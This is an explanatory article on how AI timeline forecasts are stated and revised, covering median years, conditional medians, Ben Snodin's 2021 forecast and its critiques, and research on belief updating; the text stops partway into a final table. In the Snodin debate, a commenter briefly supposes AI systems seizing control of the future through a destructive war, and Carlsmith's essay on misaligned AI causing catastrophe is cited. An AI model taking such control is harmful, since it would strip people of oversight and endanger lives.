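# AI timeline forecasts: how they are stated and how they change with study

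## What an AI timeline is and what its median year says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or of influence on the world. AI researchers, company heads, charitable funders and forecasting groups all publish them, and the research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about theirs since 2016. The published dates vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord contrasts two of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median year of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two men clearly disagree, but the gap between their dates doesn't measure by how much, because Amodei gave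 the years he thought most likely, Erdil's median is the year by which he sees an even chance, and the events they were forecasting differ somewhat.

### The event

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term this way for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added some more concrete criteria. AI would count if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also count if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI technology would count if they drove the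 transition themselves.

Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it. A related problem, raised in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is that it is far from obvious what a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would consist of.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and its definitions vary even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told survey respondents that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a conversational test, in which judges try in earnest to tell the machine from a highly capable person who can consult experts. The Forecasting Research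 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a stricter standard. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (An earlier survey used the same name for something weaker, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.) The AI Impacts surveys also ask about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out that, on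 these definitions, full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after. Yet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest survey, the year by which researchers put the chance at 50 per cent was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

### The curve

Once a forecaster has settled on an event, the timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which it arrives. Call that year T. The most useful way to draw the distribution is as a cumulative curve,

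F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

which gives the probability that the event has happened by year t. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

Forecasters rarely write down the whole curve. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gave three points in 2021: a probability of more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Surveys also collect points, with respondents giving either the probability for a set year or the year for a set probability.

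The **median year** is the first year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. A forecaster would be willing to take either side of an even-odds bet that the event happens by that year. The **modal year** is the most likely single year, when F(t) rises most. The **mean** is the average of all possible years, weighted by probability.

These can be far apart because timelines are usually lopsided, with no chance of arrival before the present but some chance of arrival very late. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modal year was 2028, though he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and the median year was 2030. His 80 per cent interval, from the year by which he gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival to the year by which he gave a 90 per cent chance, ran from 2027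 to some time after 2050.

The mean is the worst summary of a distribution with such a shape. If a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that AGI is 10 years away and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1,000 years away, the median is 10 years and the mean is 109. Averaging many people's answers causes the same problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows this with data from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of full automation gave a median answer of 70 years. Their mean answer was about 784,000 years, because a few people had entered enormous numbers.

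### When the curve stops short of 1

The event may also never happen. Civilisation could collapse first, governments could permanently ban the technology, or it could prove impossible. If a forecaster gives these outcomes some probability, the forecast's curve levels off below 1, and the gap between that level and 1 is the probability that the event never happens. Such a forecast has no finite mean. If the curve levels off below 0.5, the forecast has no median year either.

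The three forecasts below are invented. The last two rows assume that each curve runs in a straight line between the years listed.

| Probability of arrival | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| By 2035 | 15% | 38% | 18% |
| By 2045 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| By 2060 | 80% | 60% | 38% |
| By 2100 | 95% | 75% | 44% |
| Ever | 97% | 85% | 45% |
| Median year | 2045 | 2045 | none |
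| Median year, given arrival by 2100 | 2045 | 2035 | 2039 |

A and B would look identical in a list of median years, because both have a median of 2045. But B gives arrival by 2030 six times the probability that A does, and gives the event never happening five times the probability (15 per cent against 3). These differences would matter to someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme. C cannot appear in the list, although C gives arrival by 2030 twice the probability that A does.

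Some real forecasters are like C. In another set of Samotsvety forecasts, eleven people estimated the chance that somebody develops AGI by 2100. Their answers ranged from 45 to 80 per cent, with an aggregate of 73 per cent. Whoever answered 45 per cent had no median year in this century, and possibly none at any date. Similarly, Karnofsky's three points leave a third of his probability beyond 2100, and we can't tell from them how much of that third means "later" and how much means "never".

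### Medians with a condition attached

One way to get a year out of every forecaster is to ask for a conditional median: supposing the event does happen before 2100, when is it as likely as not to have happened? The condition throws away every outcome in which the event comes later or never and scales up the rest. The new curve is F(t) divided by F(2100), and it reaches one half when

F(t) = 0.5 × F(2100).

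If a forecaster gives AI a 0.8 probability of arriving by 2100, the median conditional on arrival by then is the year when the original cumulative probability reaches 0.4, which is half of 0.8. This is earlier than the unconditional median, the year when the cumulative probability reaches 0.5.

How much earlier depends on the forecaster, as the table's last row shows. The condition doesn't change A's median, because A was already nearly sure of arrival by 2100. B's median becomes ten years earlier. C, who thinks the event will probably never happen, has a conditional median of 2039, six years before A's. A reader who saw only the conditional medians would wrongly conclude that C expects the event sooner than A does.

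The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a question of this kind in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. If these were one person's numbers, multiplying by 0.8 would give unconditional chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The unconditional median would then be about 2058, if the probability rises at a steady rate between 2050 and 2065. So 2050 is not the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not, although the calculation is only approximate because the numbers are medians of many people's answers.

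Other conditions are easier to miss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible would put the unconditional date later.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

"Timelines range from 2030 to 2060" can describe one person's uncertainty or a group of people whose medians differ. Either the uncertainty or the disagreement can be large while the other is small. Ten forecasters might all have a median of 2040 while each sees a real chance of 2028 and of 2150. Or each might be sure of the date to within five years, with their medians spread across a century.

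Forecasters can therefore agree closely on the median without any of them being confident. Their forecasts also may not be independent evidence, since they read each other's work. In 2024, Convergence Analysis found that most of the recent median predictions of transformative AI (TAI) fell between 10 and 40 years ahead, and it warned about forecasters influencing each other in this way.

A group's combined curve mixes each member's uncertainty with the disagreement between members, and it can misrepresent their views. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individual researchers implicitly gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near one. The average of such answers falls between the clusters, where few researchers' answers are. He recommends publishing the range of individual answers next to the combined curve. In his analysis, which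 merges the questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gives automation by 2048 a 20 per cent chance, and the middle half of the experts give it between 1 and 60 per cent.

Combined curves can also move when nobody has changed their mind, because different people are forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks named individuals for this reason.

Ord thinks that disagreement among forecasters should widen each forecaster's own distribution. When well-informed people disagree this much and for this long, he argues, a forecaster with a narrow distribution must believe that the others have almost no chance of being closer to the truth. His own forecast for TAI has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 years to 100 years away. His argument assumes that those who disagree are equally well placed to judge, and a forecaster with better information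 than the rest has less reason to widen their distribution.

### Where the numbers come from

Two people can give the same curve on very different grounds. A **gut estimate** is a probability or a year that someone gives from intuition, without a model or written reasoning. Karnofsky suspected in 2016 that most answers to expert surveys were gut estimates.

An **inside view** is a forecast that a person builds from their own picture of how the thing will happen. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety researchers for this kind of forecast, telling them to answer from their internal model of the world and avoid deferring to others. An **outside view** starts from comparable past cases, or from what other people forecast. One analysis that Karnofsky cites ignores the technical details of AI and uses only how long people have been trying to build it, how much they have invested and their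 lack of success so far. Its central estimates were an 8 per cent chance by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100, so it has no median year this century.

An **all-things-considered forecast** is one a person makes after weighing models, intuition and other people's opinions. Karnofsky's forecast of a 50 per cent chance by 2060 is an example. He considered an outside-view estimate, a survey of researchers that implied about 50 per cent by 2060, and a model based on the computing power of the human brain that gave about 50 per cent by 2055.

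A model's output may differ from what its builder believes, though readers often confuse the two. An Epoch AI model gives a median year of 2036 for TAI with its default inputs, but *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that this is not the all-things-considered view of Epoch's staff. Lifland and colleagues likewise list their models' results separately from their own final forecasts.

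### Why people give a median year anyway

Timelines are reduced to a median year mostly for brevity. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* condenses the 2023 AI Impacts survey into a 50 per cent probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Adamczewski gives more of the curve, which reaches 20 per cent in 2031 and 80 per cent in 2110. The probability takes 16 years to rise from 20 to 50 per cent and another 63 to reach 80 per cent, so the median alone doesn't show how wide or lopsided the distribution is.

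Medians also let readers compare forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts by five types of expert, could hardly show a general reader whole distributions side by side. The median is a defensible choice as a single number. Unlike the mean, it does not depend on whether the late tail ends in 2200 or in the year 20,000, and unlike the mode, it always marks the year by which the forecast probability reaches 50%.

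The case for giving only a median year is weaker when the forecast is used for planning. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for everything later. The median year, 2030, falls in the next term, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord adds that most listeners would take "four years" to mean about three to five. Adamczewski's remedy is to give two years instead of one, stating that automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20 per cent) by 2048 and likely (80 per cent) by 2103.

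Some decisions depend on a part of the curve well away from the median. When Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI risk a major priority in 2016, the figure that mattered to Karnofsky was a probability of at least 10 per cent that TAI would arrive within 20 years.

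## Ben Snodin's forty hours: a gut estimate before and after study

In 2021 Ben Snodin tried to replace his gut estimate of when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive with one he had thought through. He spent about 40 hours on it and posted the result and his working on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He claimed no special expertise. His profile lists a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology, five years in finance and a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he left in early 2022.

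When Snodin started, his inside view had a median year for TAI of about 2100. His overall view, which also took in what other people thought, had a median of about 2070. He said both came from gut feeling and guesses. When he finished, he gave TAI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 on his inside view and about 40 per cent on his overall view, so both medians were now later than 2100.

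Snodin used "TAI" roughly as Karnofsky did, to mean AI that matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. He used "AGI" to mean a machine that equals any human on "a significant fraction of cognitive tasks" without costing more. His forecasts assume that nothing very strange, such as a global catastrophe, happens to the world unless AI causes it.

### The inside view

Snodin began by asking whether AGI would bring about TAI at all. AGI would fail to do so only if it caused no global catastrophe (he gave this 90 per cent), no extraordinary rise in economic growth (70 per cent, assuming no catastrophe) and no other unforeseen change on that scale (90 per cent, assuming neither of the others). Multiplying the three gives

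0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57,

so he put the chance that AGI would not bring TAI at 57 per cent, and the chance that it would at 43 per cent.

He then made the simplifying assumption that TAI was impossible in the worlds covered by the 57 per cent. His inside-view curve therefore can't rise above 43 per cent, however soon AGI comes, so it has no median year.

Within the remaining 43 per cent, he gave a 30 per cent chance that neural networks "will basically work". For that case he used his own, more cautious version of a model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. For the other 70 per cent he wrote down what felt right: a 1.3 per cent chance of TAI by 2030, 15 per cent by 2050, 30 per cent by 2080, 40 per cent by 2125, 50 per cent by 2200 and 80 per cent by 2300.

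These gut figures contributed an estimated 10 percentage points, or half, of his inside view's 20 per cent. A straight line between his figures for 2080 and 2125 gives about 34 per cent by 2100, and multiplying that by 0.7 and then by 0.43 gives about 10 per cent.

### The outside view

Snodin's outside view was a weighted average of other people's forecasts. He gave half the weight to the framework described earlier that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published in March 2021, which sets aside the technical details of AI. Snodin used it twice, once with Davidson's own numbers and once in a TAI-only version that kept the most TAI-like of Davidson's four groups of comparable past developments.

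He also included Cotra's model with her own numbers and the 2016 AI Impacts survey of researchers. He used Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and his own impression of an unnamed person's views to represent short timelines. For long timelines, he used a forecast by Nuño Sempere and halved its probabilities, because he guessed that Sempere saw an even chance of AGI leading to TAI. The Kokotajlo and Sempere forecasts came from *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines*, a discussion on the website LessWrong.

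The weights add up to 100 per cent. The outside view made up 80 per cent of his final forecast, so each source's share of that forecast is four fifths of its share of the outside view.

| Source | Share of outside view | Share of final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, her numbers | 20% | 16% |
| Davidson's framework, his numbers | 20% | 16% |
| Davidson's framework, TAI-only version | 30% | 24% |
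| 2016 AI Impacts survey | 10% | 8% |
| Short timelines (Kokotajlo 7%, unnamed person 3%) | 10% | 8% |
| Long timelines (Sempere, halved) | 10% | 8% |

Davidson's framework therefore had twice as much influence on the final forecast as Snodin's own inside view did.

One commenter asked why nearly all of these sources came from the effective altruism community. Snodin replied that they were the ones he knew about, that he hadn't chosen them for being from that community, and that he would be surprised if he had missed very good ones elsewhere. But he also wrote that the same community had heavily influenced his inside view, so his outside view was a weaker check on his own opinions than independent sources would have been.

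Another commenter objected to giving 10 per cent each to "short timelines people" and "long timelines people". He thought this looked like including whatever forecasts were around, without judging how well each person reasoned. Snodin accepted this as one way he could improve the process.

A more basic objection to averaging comes from a commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), who argued that it is a mistake to treat her model as one more forecast to average with the rest. The commenter thought everyone should instead start from a version of the model, put in their own assumptions, and adjust for whatever it leaves out. Snodin did some of both. He used his own version of the model for his inside view and Cotra's for his outside view.

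### Correcting for bias and combining the views

Next, Snodin listed biases that might have affected his forecasts. He sorted them by whether correcting for them would make his timelines longer or shorter, and broader or narrower, and then informally cancelled some against others. He used gut feeling to estimate the size of the remaining corrections. He added three years to his inside-view timeline and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1, and he added seven years to his outside-view timeline.

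In his final forecast, Snodin gave 20 per cent of the weight to the corrected inside view, 40 per cent to the corrected outside view and 40 per cent to the outside view without corrections. He kept the uncorrected version because the corrections felt like an inside view and he wanted to include something purer. The process had left the earliest years incomplete, so he used his best judgement to extend the curve back over roughly 2025 to 2030.

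He made the AGI forecast afterwards in much the same way. These are his results:

| Year | Chance of TAI by then | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 3% |
| 2030 | 5% | 7% |
| 2040 | 14% | 17% |
| 2050 | 21% | 25% |
| 2060 | 27% | 31% |
| 2080 | 34% | 40% |
| 2100 | 37% | 43% |

A couple of people who saw the plots were surprised that Snodin rated AGI as more likely than TAI. AI could transform the world without being general, and Snodin decided he hadn't thought enough about this. He said he would now raise the TAI figures and lower the AGI figures, perhaps by a few percentage points.

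The bias corrections made little difference to the figure for 2100. Judging by the slope of his final curve, a seven-year delay lowers the outside view for 2100 by about one point, or less than half a point after weighting. Multiplying the inside view by 1.1 adds back about the same amount. The delay matters more for 2050, lowering the final forecast by roughly two points.

### Why the median year disappeared

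Snodin gave three reasons for the change. His gut feeling about the inside view had become a bit more pessimistic. Other people's forecasts were less aggressive than he had thought. He had also come to believe that AGI might well not lead to TAI, and many of the forecasts he had been hearing were about AGI.

One of these reasons is a change in intuition, another is better knowledge of what other people had published, and the last is partly that Snodin noticed people were forecasting a different event. None is a new fact about AI, but the change was large. His inside-view probability for 2100 fell from 50 to about 20 per cent. His overall probability for 2070 fell from 50 to about 30 per cent, interpolating between the rows of the table.

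Snodin reported his starting figures in the same post as his final ones and didn't say whether he had written them down beforehand, so he may have misremembered them. His case shows that a person can abandon a gut median after a week's work, but not whether study usually makes timelines longer. He was one person reading particular sources in a particular year, and someone else might have shortened their timeline after reading the same material.

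We also do not know whether the second set of numbers was better than the first. Snodin gave a 98 per cent chance that TAI would not arrive by the end of 2025, and it did not, but a forecaster who gave 90 per cent would look almost as good.

### The dispute over the 57 per cent

The discussion was most heated over Snodin's estimate of a 57 per cent chance that AGI would not bring TAI. One commenter found the figure "very difficult to believe" and wrote that even 10 per cent would be a stretch.

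The commenter argued that AGI would amount to intelligent labour that factories can produce quickly. This labour could improve robots, which are already cheap compared with human workers wherever AI can direct them. It could also improve solar panels, which in sunny places generate as much energy in about a year as was used to make them. Untapped energy supplies are far larger than what civilisation now uses. Living things show how fast physical systems can copy themselves. Cyanobacteria can double in 6 to 12 hours, and a mouse population can grow more than 10,000-fold in a year. The commenter predicted that anyone who tried to describe in detail a world with AGI but without TAI would run into contradictions or very implausible requirements.

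Snodin replied that he and the commenter probably meant different things by AGI. The commenter seemed to be thinking of something like human minds, but better. A machine that matches people on "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks could fall well short of that. Snodin said that under the stronger definition he would probably give AGI a significantly higher chance of bringing TAI, though perhaps not as high as 90 per cent, and would expect AGI to come somewhat later.

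These two changes move the TAI forecast in opposite directions. If TAI comes only through AGI, its probability is roughly the probability of AGI multiplied by the probability that AGI leads to TAI. A stricter definition of AGI lowers the probability of AGI and raises the probability that it leads to TAI. The definitions in Snodin's sources varied too. Davidson's AGI had to perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, a much stricter requirement than Snodin's, and Snodin admitted that he hadn't checked such differences very thoroughly.

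Most of the 57 per cent depends on economic growth, which the definition doesn't settle. Snodin gave only a 30 per cent chance that AGI would push growth above 20 per cent a year for a couple of decades. When someone asked why he thought automation was so hard, he said he had no strong arguments, but mentioned his experience with an automated trading system and a half-remembered argument by the economist Robin Hanson that automation had proceeded steadily. In his post, he also cited conversations with Phil Trammell, who had given him the impression that a new technology would struggle to produce growth that fast.

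The critic pointed out that Hanson expects annual growth of more than 400,000 per cent once machines can fully substitute for human labour. The critic added that the usual economic arguments for slow growth mostly rest on the assumption that nobody will build such machines, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if somebody did.

A second critic thought growth was the wrong test. For instance, AI systems could gain control over the future through a war that destroyed most of the economy, and this would surely count as transformative. Snodin answered that he had given some probability to changes that didn't involve growth, though not much. He conceded that he hadn't thought hard about the different ways AI might transform the world.

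Based on this exchange, 57 per cent is hard to defend for AGI as most people understand it. It is more reasonable for the weaker AI that Snodin defined, but his case for slow growth still had little support.

Yet accepting the objection would have changed his final forecast only slightly. In his inside view, the chance that AGI brings TAI would rise from 43 to 90 per cent, and the chance of TAI by 2100 from 20 to about 42 per cent. But the inside view has only a fifth of the final weight, so the final forecast would rise from 37 to about 41 per cent, still too low to give a median year this century.

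Changing the weights wouldn't help much either. The final figure implies that the outside view gave TAI about a 41 per cent chance by 2100. With the critic's number, both views would be in the low 40s, so any average of them would be too. The inside view lacks a median because of the 57 per cent, but the overall forecast lacks one mainly because of the sources in the outside view. Snodin himself said the results were especially sensitive to his choice of those sources.

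The second critic also noticed that Snodin deferred to other people inconsistently. He gave their forecasts 80 per cent of the weight when estimating the date, but relied on his own unusual opinion about whether AGI would bring TAI. Snodin explained that the 57 per cent was only an input to his inside view, and that only the finished curves represented his overall view. Those curves give TAI a 37 per cent chance by 2100 and AGI a 43 per cent chance. If TAI requires AGI, the ratio implies that AGI leads to TAI about 86 per cent of the time, twice the figure in his inside view, because averaging had removed most of his disagreement with everyone else.

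### How much intuition remained

Snodin used judgement at every stage, though his method looks far more systematic than a gut estimate. He relied on intuition for the three probabilities behind the 57 per cent, half of the inside view's result for 2100, the choice and weights of the outside forecasts, the bias corrections and the earliest part of the curve.

The corrections barely changed the figure for 2100, but weighting the inside and outside views equally would have lowered it from 37 to about 31 per cent. Snodin called the weights he chose "pretty arbitrary".

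A forecaster can also adjust such a model until it gives the expected answer. A note in Snodin's *All of Ben Snodin's Comments + Replies* discusses this problem, using AI timelines as the example. Someone dislikes their model's result, so they change one or two assumptions and get something closer to what they believed before. Snodin thought this was legitimate when the first result was impossible or extremely unlikely, since something in the model must then be wrong. Otherwise he saw value in working out what the assumptions imply. His own forecast ended far from his starting guess, so he doesn't seem to have adjusted his model to match it.

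Kokotajlo later debated the general method with Snodin, who had defended mixing inside and outside views by intuition as acceptable for quick work. Kokotajlo answered that the method probably does beat intuition alone, but only because it forces people to think more and learn more about the case. He thought dividing the considerations into any other two groups would probably work about as well. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the modelling behind *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo worked on, in similar terms, arguing that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is plausible, but neither argument comes with a test of whether the resulting forecasts are more accurate.

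Snodin wrote that having concrete numbers felt like a significant moment, but that it still wasn't clear to him how much he "really" believed them. He found it hard to accept, for example, that there was a 5 per cent chance of 20 per cent annual growth from 2030 onwards. One reason may be that his other figures imply a chance of only about 2 per cent. He gave AGI a 7 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 30 per cent chance of causing such growth. The 5 per cent was his overall figure for TAI, and he had taken most of that forecast from people who expected more of AGI than he did.

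### What he has said since

In 2021 Snodin combined forecasts by averaging their probabilities. In a later discussion he became more confident that it is better to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 25.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent. Using this method to combine his final inside and outside views would have changed his figure for 2100 by less than a percentage point. It could have made more difference within the outside view, where the forecasts differed widely.

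When a discussion of nanotechnology touched on AI timelines, Snodin declined to pursue the subject, writing that he had no great insights to offer. His work has since moved much closer to it. His current profile, *Benedict Bruckamp (formerly Ben Snodin)*, lists a job at the UK AI Security Institute and contract work for METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He now leads work on model evaluations at SaferAI. His 2021 forecast predates all of these jobs, so it is a poor guide to his current views.

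## Whether thinking longer improves an estimate: a rule of probability and the experiments

Snodin's case doesn't show whether thinking longer improves a forecast. Probability theory doesn't answer that question either, but it does limit how a consistent forecaster can expect to change their mind. Psychologists have tested whether people's estimates improve when they think again, mostly using questions with known answers.

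### Three causes of drift

A forecaster's estimate can change because of reflection, new evidence or a different definition of the event. Reflection means working through what the forecaster already knew, for instance by noticing that two of their beliefs conflict. New evidence might be a research result, a more capable AI system, or another year in which the event didn't happen.

When the definition changes, the forecaster is answering a different question. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are 56 years apart, so someone who switched from one event to the other could move their date that far without learning or rethinking anything.

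These causes often act together, as they did in Snodin's case. Separating them still helps, because the rule below applies only while the claim stays the same.

### Today's probability and tomorrow's

Take a fixed claim, such as "transformative AI (TAI) arrives by 2045". A consistent forecaster's probability for it today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each of those is:

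P(now) = E[P(later)].

If the average on the right were higher, the forecaster would already expect the evidence to favour the claim and should raise their probability now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through this rule in an essay about the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, which he calls "doom". In an example from Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, someone is 80 per cent sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of doom at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Their probability today should therefore be

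0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The rule allows a forecaster to foresee the probable direction of their next change of mind, although people often think it doesn't. In this example, the person has an 80 per cent chance of becoming more worried by 8 points and a 20 per cent chance of becoming less worried by 32 points. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel. A forecaster should change their estimate now if they expect it to move on average, but not merely because it will probably move in one direction.

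The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. A forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow to x times its current value. Someone at 10 per cent, for example, can't consistently think there is more than a one in two chance that they will later be at 20 per cent. Even if every other possibility took them down to zero, the average of their possible later estimates would be above 10 per cent.

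Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave doom by 2070 a 5 per cent chance, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He had also given a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by 2070, which implied only about an 8 per cent chance of doom if they did. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be far more worried than that. He could have noticed the mismatch in 2021 by comparing his own numbers, so the change came more from reflection than from new evidence.

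The rule assumes that forecasters trust their later judgement. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a flying phobia who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board. They shouldn't raise it in advance, because they have good reason to think the later estimate will be worse. He also warns against clinging to an old number to look consistent. If the earlier figure was wrong, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and change it.

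The rule allows large revisions. Snodin's probability of TAI by 2070 fell from 50 to about 30 per cent, so his probability of no TAI by then rose from 50 to about 70 per cent, a factor of 1.4. Before he started, he could have given a rise of that size a probability as high as 71 per cent without breaking the rule.

### Why a median year can recede without an error

The rule applies to probabilities but not to median years. Suppose a forecaster thinks that TAI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and that nothing they could learn would change this. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.95 to the power t, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years. For every year that passes without TAI, the forecaster's median year moves one year later, because the median is still 13.5 years away.

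Anyone tracking only this forecaster's median would see it slip again and again, and might conclude that the forecaster kept making the same mistake. The probabilities show no mistake. At the start, the chance of arrival by year 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Five years later there are two possibilities. TAI has arrived, with a chance of about 23 per cent, and the probability of arrival by year 20 is now 1. Or it hasn't, with a chance of about 77 per cent, and the probability has dropped to 54 per cent. The average is

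0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 54% ≈ 64%,

just as the rule requires. The forecaster could have said in advance that the figure would probably fall, and was still right not to lower it.

The rule doesn't hold for medians. The median starts at year 13.5. If TAI arrives within the five years, the median becomes the arrival date, and otherwise it becomes year 18.5. The average of these later medians, weighted by their probabilities, is about year 15. The rule does hold for the mean year when it is finite, but the mean is a poor summary for the reasons given earlier.

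Constant yearly odds are a simplification. If the forecaster were instead sure that TAI would come within 20 years, with every date equally likely, the median would move from year 10 to year 12.5 after five years without arrival, half as fast as under constant odds. When nothing else changes, a year without arrival can make the median year later but not earlier. So if a forecaster's median year gets earlier over time, something else must have shortened their timeline. Their probability for a fixed date and definition is a better check for inconsistency than their median.

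### Measuring whether beliefs move too much

Even with probabilities, it is hard to tell from one revision whether a forecaster is reasoning well, but it is easier from a long series. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a test that compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much more certain the person becomes. The test doesn't require expert opinion about what the right beliefs would have been.

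One measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100 per cent. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If a person updates consistently, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25 per cent, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 0 or 100 per cent, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. Each outcome of the first toss happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

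A person whose estimate keeps swinging between 50 and 70 per cent accumulates movement without becoming more certain. Overreacting to news produces too much movement, and so does forgetting what one believed before the news came. Underreacting, or clinging to an early opinion, produces too little.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a lasting personal habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. In *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025), a survey of what Americans expected to earn, beliefs moved more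 than five times as much as uncertainty fell. Simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the gap.

Inconsistent updating by a single AI forecaster would be hard to detect with this test. For someone who starts at 50 per cent, the movement has to pass 2.69 before researchers can reject consistent updating with 95 per cent confidence. A change of 20 points adds only 0.04, so a forecaster who moved by 20 points every year would take 68 years to pass that threshold. Augenblick and Rabin suspect that the true threshold is nearer 1.3, but passing that would still take 33 years. The test also requires probabilities. They prove that any series of expected values, such as someone's changing estimates of a mean year, could come from consistent updating, so researchers can't show inconsistency without also knowing how uncertain the person was each time.

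Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets that people revise their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. Most AI news is probably weak evidence about a date decades away, in which case forecasters who follow it closely would tend to revise too much from week to week. They might also revise too little when something important happens.

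### Averaging a second guess with the first

Carlsmith reports that his worry about AI varies from day to day. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, suggested to him that a person can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which evidence they happen to be thinking about. If that is right, part of any gut estimate is random noise, and averaging several estimates from the same person should remove some of it.

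Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this idea in 2008 by asking participants eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Afterwards they unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each answer, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Leuven after registering their plan in advance. The errors below are averages of the squared distance from the truth, so lower is better.

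| Experiment | Timing of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
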